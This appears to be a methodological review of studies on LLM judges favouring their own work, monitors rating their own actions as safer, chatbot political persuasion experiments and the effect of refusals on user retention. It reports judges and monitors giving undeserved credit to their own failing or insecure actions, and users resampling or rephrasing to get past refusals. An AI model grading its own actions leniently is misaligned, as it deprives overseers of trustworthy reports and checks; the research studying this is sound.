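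In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for self-preference on 100 everyday questions. Two reference judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders, and the researchers recorded how often it chose its own both times. As a baseline, they measured how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

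LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. In total, eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

For the balance check, three people sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which is fairly good given that the researchers had picked difficult cases. But the two reference judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. Some matched answers therefore probably differed in quality, and a model whose answers are slightly better than their scores would look self-preferring.

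The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues say. They intend it to cancel out a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. But their definition counts each pair of other models' answers once in each direction, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge picks the same winner when the order changes, whatever its preferences are. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

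Matching on equal quality also drops every pair in which one answer is clearly better. The results therefore cover only near ties, where a small bias can decide the winner, and don't measure how often a judge would prefer its own answer to a clearly better one.

### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) studied those cases in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They used 16 models and nine datasets to reproduce four earlier studies of self-preference, including the one that introduced the DBG score.

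Suppose that a judge has answered a mathematics question wrongly and a reference model has answered it correctly. The researchers show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own wrong one, say 40%. They then find another model that also got the question wrong, and put that model's answer in place of the judge's. If the judge votes for this wrong answer with a probability of 35%, its excess preference for itself is 5 points. In symbols,

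Δs(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R).

Here x is the question, o_J is the judge's answer, o_K is the other model's equally wrong answer, and o_R is the reference model's answer. The function s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers in the brackets. If several other models got the question wrong, the researchers average over them. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the excess is greater than zero, dividing the mean of Δs by its standard error. For tasks without a single correct answer, "wrong" means that the gold judges preferred the reference model's answer.

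The next table works through two of the results. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test, and AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B on QuALITY | Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for its own worse answer | 33.5% | 43.5% |
| Vote for another model's worse answer | 41.1% | 20.6% |
| Difference in points | −7.6 | 22.9 |
| Cases | 2,341 | 324 |

Llama voted for its own wrong answers a third of the time, which earlier methods would have counted as self-preference. But it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often. Gemma, in contrast, was more than twice as likely to vote for a worse answer if the answer was its own.

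Across the experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, though 51% of the results still showed a statistically significant excess. The average includes reductions of more than 100%. For example, Llama's fall from 33.5% to −7.6% counts as a reduction of 122.7%, while Gemma's counts as 47.4%. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Attributing the effect to uncertainty is also an interpretation. The experiment shows that judges often vote for wrong answers whoever wrote them, but they might do so because they are guessing or because they share the other model's misconception.

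For the Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, the baseline reverses the conclusion about size. Llama 3.1 70B is the reference model throughout.

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
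| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge performed close to chance, so its high DBG score is weak evidence of favouritism. The largest judge seldom voted for a worse answer, but it did so twice as often when the answer was its own. The 32B model is still a better choice of judge than the 0.5B one because it makes far fewer mistakes in total. But its mistakes tend to benefit Qwen, so they don't cancel out across models.

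### Are two wrong answers equally bad?

Matching answers only on being wrong is crude, because some wrong answers are better than others. One model may make an error in the last line of a proof while another writes nonsense, and a judge that prefers the near miss is judging well. If the judge's own answers are more often the near misses, this preference would look like self-preference.

To check balance, Roytburg and colleagues compared each judge's overall win rate with that of its partners. The correlation was 0.85, and the two rates were usually close. This suggests that the models had similar general ability, but it doesn't establish that two particular wrong answers are equally bad. The researchers therefore tried two stricter kinds of matching. One kept only partners that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. The other kept only the two partners whose overall accuracy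 was closest to the judge's. The table gives the excess preference in points for four of the 11 judges, averaged over tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All partners | Same wrong answer | Closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
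| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |

Roytburg and colleagues regard the three methods as consistent. That seems fair for Qwen2.5 72B. But the excess for Qwen2.5 32B shrank by two thirds with partners of similar accuracy and was no longer clearly different from zero, and the estimate for Llama 3.3 tripled when the partners had made the same mistake. Stricter matching makes the answers more alike but leaves fewer of them, so the estimates are also noisier.

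The same trade-off limits what we can learn from the method about strong models. Qwen2.5 72B had only 20 usable cases on the mathematics test because it got so few questions wrong. Those questions were probably unusually hard, and its behaviour on them may not carry over to easier ones.

### Do the reference judges share a bias?

For open-ended instructions, translation and truthfulness, the baseline relies on the gold judges to decide which answer is worse. Suppose all three gold judges are biased against Gemma's style and mark some of its good answers as worse. Gemma would be right to vote for those answers, but the method would count its votes as favouritism. A partner whose answer really was worse wouldn't correct the mistake.

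The gold judges agreed with one another well beyond chance, with kappa values of 0.60 to 0.68 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found direct evidence of this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They looked at programming tests that all 12 models' code had failed, so "fail" was always the correct verdict. Five judges from different families still agreed more than chance would predict about which of these failures to mark as passes.

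But shared bias can't explain all of the self-preference. For mathematics, programming and general knowledge, an answer key or a program determined which answers were correct. On these tasks, 16 of the 33 results in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* stayed significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference also occurs when a judge only has to decide whether an output meets a single criterion. Their 12 models wrote and judged outputs for three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems with automatic tests, and HealthBench has criteria for medical advice, many of them subjective. For each judge, the researchers calculated

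ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 38.0% of its own failures but only 1.9% of those by models outside its family. The ratio of these two rates is about 20, and a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On IFEval, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so.

Part of GPT-5's ratio arises because it rarely fails and its mistakes are hard to spot. A committee of five judges, only one of them GPT-5, passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as other models' failures. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with three similarly capable models, one at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5's ratio was still between 5.5 and 12.3, with 209 to 247 tests per comparison. However, the two programs may have failed the same test for different reasons.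 If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it could misread it again when judging, and would then approve its own mistake but not the other model's.

The researchers also grouped outputs by length, by familiarity and by whether the judge recognised them as its own. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for a model to predict. The table gives the ratio across judges within some of the groups.

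| Outputs | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Most familiar quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Recognised as the judge's own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Not recognised | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Self-preference partly remained after the code was grouped by familiarity. Among equally familiar code, judges still favoured their own, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.61 for the ratio. The less familiar quarters contain too few of a judge's own outputs to settle the question (a lack of overlap).

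On LiveCodeBench, judges favoured the outputs they recognised as their own and were hard on those they didn't. This suggests that recognition causes the bias, but believing that code is correct could also make a judge more likely to claim it as its own. The recognised group would then contain more undeserved passes even if recognition had no effect on the verdict.

Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they examined favoured familiar text about equally whether or not they had written it. Awuni and colleagues found that adjusting for familiarity reduced the family effect by 61%. Familiarity is then a mediator, because a judge finds its own text familiar and therefore scores it higher. Someone who wants a fair ranking should keep this part of the effect in the estimate, since it gives the judge's own model an undeserved advantage. Adjusting for familiarity makes sense only for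 testing whether judges respond to anything else about their own work.

HealthBench has no automatic check, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five large judges, one from each family. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 1.00, meaning no self-preference, but 1.26 when the researchers removed its family from the vote. The two Llama judges had ratios of about 0.7 and 0.8, so they were harder on their own answers than on others'. Grading its own answer raised a judge's odds of giving undeserved credit about 2.2 times as much for criteria on emergency referrals as for criteria without a listed theme (95% interval 1.2 to 3.9). A medical chatbot that grades itself could therefore be lenient about failures to send patients to hospital.

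### The same answer under different judges

When different judges score the same answer, researchers don't need to find another answer of equal quality to compare it with. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied this design to recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers measured bias as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

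All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Some of this gap comes from the outside judges' bias towards their own answers. If every judge moves its own answer up by m places, it pushes each of the other seven down by m/7 on average, and the measured gap is 8m/7. A gap of 1.22 would then mean each judge moves its own answer up by about 1.07 places. But the outside judges always included another model from the same developer, which could hide part of the bias.

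The design rules out differences in quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model might rate its own answer higher than other judges do because it still holds the outdated belief about a drug dose that led to the answer, or because it alone knows a new guideline. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, therefore adds human labels. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same measure for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and model.

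*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference bias in gpt-oss-120B, which scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the average from three other judges. The summaries were of similar length, which removes one possible source of self-preference. However, only one model judged itself, so the study could have missed a small effect.

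In all of these comparisons, a judge's own answers reflect its style and beliefs, so matching can't isolate the effect of authorship. Telling a judge who wrote a text can change its scores even when the attribution is false, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.

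## Experiments that change only who is said to be the author

An experimenter can show a judge the same text twice and change only its apparent author. In simplified form, a judge's rating of an item is

rating = q + s + a,

where q is the item's quality, s is the judge's taste for its style and content, and a is the effect of what the judge takes its authorship to be. Matching tries to find a second item with the same q, and it usually leaves s uncontrolled. If the item stays the same, q and s cancel out, and only the change in a remains, apart from random variation between runs.

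Researchers still need an independent answer, such as the result of a software test, to tell which of the two ratings is more accurate.

### Three presentations of the same action

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used this design on 10 models that wrote code or operated a computer. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In one task, models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software problems and then rated how correct the patches were. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked.

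| Presentation | Where the judge sees the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In a user's message, with no sign that the judge wrote it | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In the judge's own earlier reply | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Out of 100 such pairs, the judge therefore misordered about 1 in a fresh context, 8 in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format.

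Adding two points to every rating would not change the AUROC, because the patches would stay in the same order. The AUROC fell, which means the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. A monitor (a model that checks actions for danger or error) with this bias would be most lenient toward the actions it should flag.

The bias also affected ratings of risk. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such extreme reversals were rare, but 5 to 10 times as common in this direction as in the other. Giving a model more room to reason before it answered didn't consistently reduce the bias.

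### Which judge scored 0.99?

The fall from 0.99 measures the effect of presentation only if the same judge produced all three figures. Khullar and colleagues first describe the 0.99 as a baseline for models judging their own patches, which implies that the same judge did. But they also report 0.99 for judging another model's patches in the previous-turn and same-turn formats, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. A figure caption gives a third description, in which GPT-5 rates its own code and Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code.

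The paper seems to report two separate results of 0.99. In the first, a judge assesses its own patches in a fresh context, so the difference from 0.92 and 0.89 is due to how the patches are presented. In the second, a judge assesses patches it didn't write. If the caption is right, that comparison also changes the judge, and Sonnet 4 may be better than GPT-5 at assessing these patches. The paper doesn't make clear whether 0.92 and 0.89 belong to Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

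Khullar and colleagues also found evidence of the bias that doesn't depend on these figures. For each pair of judge and author, they calculated how much the judge's average rating changed between a fresh context and the previous-turn format. This compares each judge with itself, and the changes were largest when the judge and author were the same model.

### Apparent and actual authorship

That last result also helps with a weakness of the design. The three presentations differ in more than the apparent author, since the patch moves from the user's message to the model's own reply, and models might go easier on anything in their own replies. If so, they should also go easier on another model's patch when the experimenter inserts it there, but in the coding tasks this effect was often weak or absent. The bias appeared mostly when the conversation presented the code as the judge's own and the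 judge had in fact written it.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In computer-use scenarios where the experimenters had written all the actions in advance, ratings still shifted noticeably. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being forced to click it. But when models judged essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten were harsher if the essay was presented as their own. The average shift was about half a point toward harsher ratings.

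Developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions could therefore miss the bias. The monitor might do well in the test but worse in use, when it reviews actions it has just taken.

Models may treat their own text differently for reasons other than favouritism. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error in a user's message but leave the identical error alone in their own output. On its measure of this gap, where 0% means no difference, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. The average for fourteen open models was 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%. The models could evidently find many of these errors, but they may just have learned from text in which writers seldom correct themselves.

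### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose ingredients for a story instead of writing prose. Each of ten models chose the 20 most useful ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. No selection was objectively correct, but the models had recognisable tastes. A simple statistical classifier identified the author of a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

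In the first experiment, the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but good selections also scored well with other judges. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's skill at choosing, judges still favoured their own selections by 0.18 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the figure was 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06).

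Those two judges gave nearly everything the same few scores. As with the DBG score, a judge that can't tell good work from bad can seem to favour itself, so there is good reason to leave these two out. But opposite biases among judges can also produce an average near zero. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 points. Blind evaluation therefore removed self-preference on average, but not necessarily for each judge.

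In the second experiment, the judges scored selections under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Each label was true half the time. Scores averaged about 4.9 under the first label and 4.5 under the second, regardless of who had made the selection. This doesn't show that actual authorship has no effect, because the researchers had picked pairs of selections that the judge scored almost equally when blind. The label's effect doesn't depend on that matching, since every selection appeared under both labels.

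Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points above the blind scores, and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28. About two thirds of the gap was therefore a penalty for selections labeled "other". But Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for "own" selections and left the others almost unchanged, while GPT-5.5 only marked down the others. A tester who tries to make a judge impartial by telling it that another model wrote the text may make it too harsh.

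### Do explicit labels matter?

Khullar and colleagues concluded that explicit labels have little effect. They told judges that an insecure patch was the judge's own, that it was another model's, or nothing about its author, and each judge's average scores typically stayed within half a point of one another. Chae and colleagues concluded that labels alone can bias a judge. The next table puts the differences on a common scale and shows that the two results are closer than these conclusions suggest.

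The table's last row comes from Anthropic, which uses Claude models to grade other Claude models' behaviour and so tests them for favouritism. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic compared the scores the model gave to the same records of bad behaviour when the prompt attributed them to Claude and when it attributed them to another leading model.

| Items judged | Difference between labels | Share of the scale's range |
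|---|---|---|
| Story ingredients (Chae and colleagues) | 0.43 points on a scale of 1 to 7 | 7% |
| Research proposals, overall score (Chae and colleagues) | 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Insecure code (Khullar and colleagues) | Typically within 0.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10 | Up to 5% |
| Records of agents' behaviour (Anthropic) | 0.1 points on a ten-point scale | 1% |

A half-point shift in the code experiment would be nearly as large, relative to the scale, as the one Chae and colleagues call a bias. Khullar and colleagues call it small because they compare it with the much larger effect of putting a model's own patch in its earlier reply. Still, the story ingredients produced the largest labelling effect, which several differences between the experiments could explain.

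The most plausible explanation is the task. A judge of story ingredients has little evidence to use, so a label can easily change the score, whereas code contains evidence of whether it is safe. The essay *The Quiet Bundling* describes a similar test in which 25 pieces of Python code carried random labels, such as "Claude", "Codex" or "a human programmer". Neither company's coding agent clearly favoured its own company's name, though a test this small could have missed a bias of 1%. Similarly, clinicians' knowledge of the treatment seemed to matter more for subjective outcomes.

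The wording also differed, because Chae and colleagues told the judge that it had earlier chosen these ingredients as the most useful for a story, which reminds it of a commitment as well as naming an author. Chae and colleagues also cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to underrate itself, but both models may have been responding to the names' reputations. Anthropic's test has the same ambiguity, because a Claude model could favour the name Claude without treating the work as its own.

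Anthropic ran an earlier version of the test for Claude Mythos Preview, using records from a model that wasn't among the judges, so no judge could recognise its own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured records labelled as Claude's, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points. The choice of judge can therefore change the measured bias even when the task and labels stay the same.

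The label's effect also depends on which outcome is measured. For research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility by 0.12 points. Feasibility scores alone would have suggested that judges are harder on themselves. A crossed experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same judges both kinds of task with both wordings.

### A fresh context or a different judge

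A developer who wants a less involved judge can give the same model a fresh context or use a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares the two. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and reviewers then listed the errors they found. Their F1 score combines the share of planted errors they found with the share of their reported errors that matched a planted one.

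| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in the original conversation | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6 in the original conversation, second review | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6 in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |

Only the second review in the original conversation differed significantly from the review in a fresh session. An earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), at first reported that a review in a fresh session also beat a single review in the original conversation, but that advantage came from the first of three runs and wasn't significant in the average of all three.

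The experiment may have been a weak test of the fresh-context benefit that Khullar and colleagues found, although its result looks like evidence against that benefit. The errors were added to the finished work in separate sessions, so the reviewer in the original conversation hadn't just made them itself, and self-attribution bias tends to be weaker then. The scoring program also compared the reviewers' words with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so some of the fresh session's correct answers could have been marked wrong. Song also couldn't check the records of Opus's reviews against the model's raw output.

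Different models found partly different errors. One fresh review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Opus. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair (52% against 57% on the 29 items where all the reviews succeeded), a difference that wasn't significant. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was as independent of Opus as GPT-5.4 was, but did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

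The evidence therefore best supports a narrow version of the claim that uninvolved evaluators judge better, which is that a model judges its own recent work more accurately in a fresh context than in the conversation that produced it. Hiding the author is also sensible, particularly for subjective scores, where it avoids both the bonus judges give their own work and the penalty they give others'. It can't remove every advantage, since the judges of medical answers in the previous section favoured their own answers without seeing any names. A fresh context can't remove every error either, because the model may still have the misunderstanding that caused its mistake. A different model can catch the mistake if it understands the problem correctly and is capable enough to notice, so a developer should check its accuracy before relying on its independence.

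## Randomised and natural experiments with users

Some of the harms feared from AI happen to users during a conversation, such as when a chatbot changes their political views or encourages a delusion. Measuring these effects requires studying people, who normally choose their own models, so differences between the users of each model can confound the comparison. Researchers can prevent this by assigning people to models at random.

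### Assigning people to models at random

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two such experiments with 19,145 paid survey participants. Most either talked with a chatbot that tried to change their mind or got a placebo, such as an unrelated video. The topic was a $15 federal minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, another group watched a campaign advertisement in favour of the lower fees. The researchers compared how many people in each group ended up agreeing with the position the chatbot argued for.

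The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants. Each of its four models talked with 1,206 to 1,251 people. The groups' average ages ranged from 42.7 to 43.6, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of 19 measured traits. Random assignment should also balance traits that nobody measured, which matching can't do.

People who drop out after assignment can undo this balance. If a pushy model drove away the people it annoyed, only the receptive ones would remain. Between 2.7% and 3.2% of the final answers were missing for each model, so dropouts probably didn't affect the comparison much.

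The table gives the effects in percentage points. The researchers also randomised whether they told the chatbot just to persuade or to persuade with facts and evidence.

| Model | Both instructions | Plain instructions | Instructions to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

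Claude was more persuasive than Grok in all four combinations of topic and side (for or against a policy). Combining the four differences gives Claude a lead of about 7 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 10. The separate 95% confidence intervals for Claude (8.7 to 28.6) and Grok (5.9 to 17.8) are wide enough to overlap despite this lead because every model's effect varied between topics and sides.

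One comparison in the first experiment, in August 2025, was no longer randomised because a campaign advertisement against the minimum wage failed to play. The researchers instead used an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier experiment, whose participants were somewhat older and had different political views. After the researchers weighted those participants to resemble the new sample, the estimate fell to 5.9 points. Chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points on this topic, which is more than either estimate for the advertisement, but the size of the difference depends on the weighting.

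### What random assignment leaves open

Because the groups had the same mix of people, the differences between them must come from the models as the researchers ran them. But the models differed in several ways, including tone, how they argued and how much they wrote (GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation and Gemini 562). Randomly assigning people to models can't show which of these differences changed their minds.

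The ranking also depends on the instructions. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with plain instructions and the least persuasive when told to use information. These estimates are imprecise, but the older GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A claim that one model is more persuasive than another should therefore specify the instructions.

To find out what made the chatbots persuasive, Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. People changed their views most in conversations where the chatbot urged them to act, for example by signing a petition. However, nobody assigned the strategies at random. A chatbot might suggest a petition only after someone has started to agree, in which case the agreement caused the suggestion. Chen and colleagues present these results as associations and say that a causal claim would require assigning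 strategies at random.

In the November experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's opinion, so that opinion determined which side it took. Claude moved opinion by 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and by 11.8 when it argued against one. Claude may argue better for these policies than against them, or the people who opposed them may have been easier to persuade. This ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons of models arguing for the same side.

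The experiments measured how well models persuade when instructed to. A less persuasive model could be called safer in that respect, but refusals had almost no effect on the results, since in the November experiment a chatbot declined in only one conversation. The results also don't show how much each model influences its own customers, who may differ from paid survey participants and mostly use chatbots that haven't been instructed to persuade them.

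### Refusals that depend on chance

Randomly assigning refusals would be harder, because a company would have to let its model answer some risky requests it would normally refuse. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead looked for a natural experiment in existing chat logs to find out whether a refusal makes users leave.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one log, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once, and the difference was largely due to chance.

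In this study, the treatment T is 1 if an AI judge classifies the model's first reply as a refusal and 0 otherwise. The outcome Y is 1 if the user sends another message. The estimand is the average effect of refusal on the conversations that actually received one:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1].

Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. Kireyev studied 15 models in two public conversation datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept only prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. He adjusted for this risk score and for an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.

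One of his methods matches each refused prompt with an answered one that has a similar embedding and risk score. This comes closest to relying only on chance differences in whether the model refuses, but it leaves out most of the data. The open model Vicuna-13b refused 537 times, but only 61 pairs were available. The main estimates therefore use every conversation, including those without a close match.

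### How the doubly robust estimate works

Kireyev's main method needs two predictions for each conversation. The first, m(X), is the probability that the user would continue if the model answered a prompt with characteristics X. The second, e(X), is the propensity score, here the probability that the model refuses. Each conversation then contributes

ψ = [T(Y − m(X)) − (1 − T) · e(X)/(1 − e(X)) · (Y − m(X))] / p,

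where p is the share of all conversations with a refusal. The average of ψ is the estimated effect.

In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, the user left, although the predicted probability of continuing after an answer was 29.3%. With p = 0.163, this conversation contributes −0.293/0.163, or about −1.80. The user who got an answer also left, despite a predicted probability of 37.1%. That conversation has a propensity score of 0.497 and contributes about +2.24. The predictions for the two identical prompts differ because they come from models trained on different parts of the data, so no conversation influences its own prediction. The contributions average −0.134 over all 36,410 conversations, a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

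An invented example shows why the method needs both predictions. Suppose that 30% of users continue after a refusal, and that m(X) predicts 45% for the same users after an answer. The uncorrected estimate of the loss is 15 points. The method then compares m(X) with what users did in answered conversations, giving more weight to those whose prompts the model was likely to refuse. If 40% of these users continued where m(X) predicted 45%, the prediction was 5 points too high, and the corrected loss is 10 points.

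Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because, in large samples, it is right if either prediction is right. If m(X) is accurate, there is no error to correct, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If e(X) is accurate, weighting makes the answered conversations resemble the refused ones, and the correction removes the error in m(X). But if something outside X influences both refusals and users' behaviour, both predictions can be wrong.

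Chance also explains less of the refusals than the natural experiment suggests. If refusals were random, prompts would not predict them, and the AUROC of the propensity scores would be about 0.5. In the WildChat results precise enough to use, it was between 0.88 and 0.95. Most of the variation in refusals therefore came from differences between prompts, so the main estimates depend heavily on how well the embedding and the risk score capture those differences. The estimates from near-duplicate pairs usually agreed with the main ones, with a median gap of 1.2 points, but the two estimates for the first version of GPT-4 were −30.6 and −17.4.

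### What refusals cost

There were 19 combinations of model and sample, counting four GPT models twice because each appears in two samples. Thirteen combinations gave precise enough estimates, and seven of those showed a statistically significant loss of users. The table lists these seven and two others.

| Model and sample | Effect of refusal in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
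| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general conversations | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, extra sample of risky conversations | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

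Koala-13b's users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjustment reduced the gap to about 3 points. People who send the riskiest prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, and those prompts are also refused most often, so most of the unadjusted gap came from differences between prompts rather than the refusals.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev traced to persistent users. Of all messages after a refusal, 41% were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often produced what it had refused. Of the rest, 78% repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. Many conversations came from the same people, so treating them as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of 6.0 to 10.3 points. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different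 users, the effect shrank to 1.9 points and was no longer significant.

Repeat users also complicate the negative results. In the three largest samples from WildChat, 77 to 84% of the near-duplicate pairs came from the same IP address. If someone gets a refusal, opens a new conversation and pastes in the same prompt, the first conversation counts as a lost user although the person hasn't left, and the second exists only because of the refusal. This breaks the assumption that one conversation's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Matching different users doesn't fully solve the problem, because a refused user may still have retried in a new conversation.

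Llama-2-13b-chat refused too often for the method to work well. It refused 68% of the risky prompts, and for nearly half of them its estimated probability of refusing was above 90%. It answered few comparable prompts, so the refused and answered groups overlapped too little. The estimated loss was 24.5 points, with an interval 23 points wide, and it fell to 18.0 points when the analysis was limited to less predictable prompts.

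The results also depend on which judge identifies the refusals. With a different AI judge, Vicuna-13b's loss fell from 7.1 to 1.8 points and was no longer significant, while the three GPT-4 versions in the table still lost between 6.8 and 13.8 points.

### Why these losses can't rank models by safety

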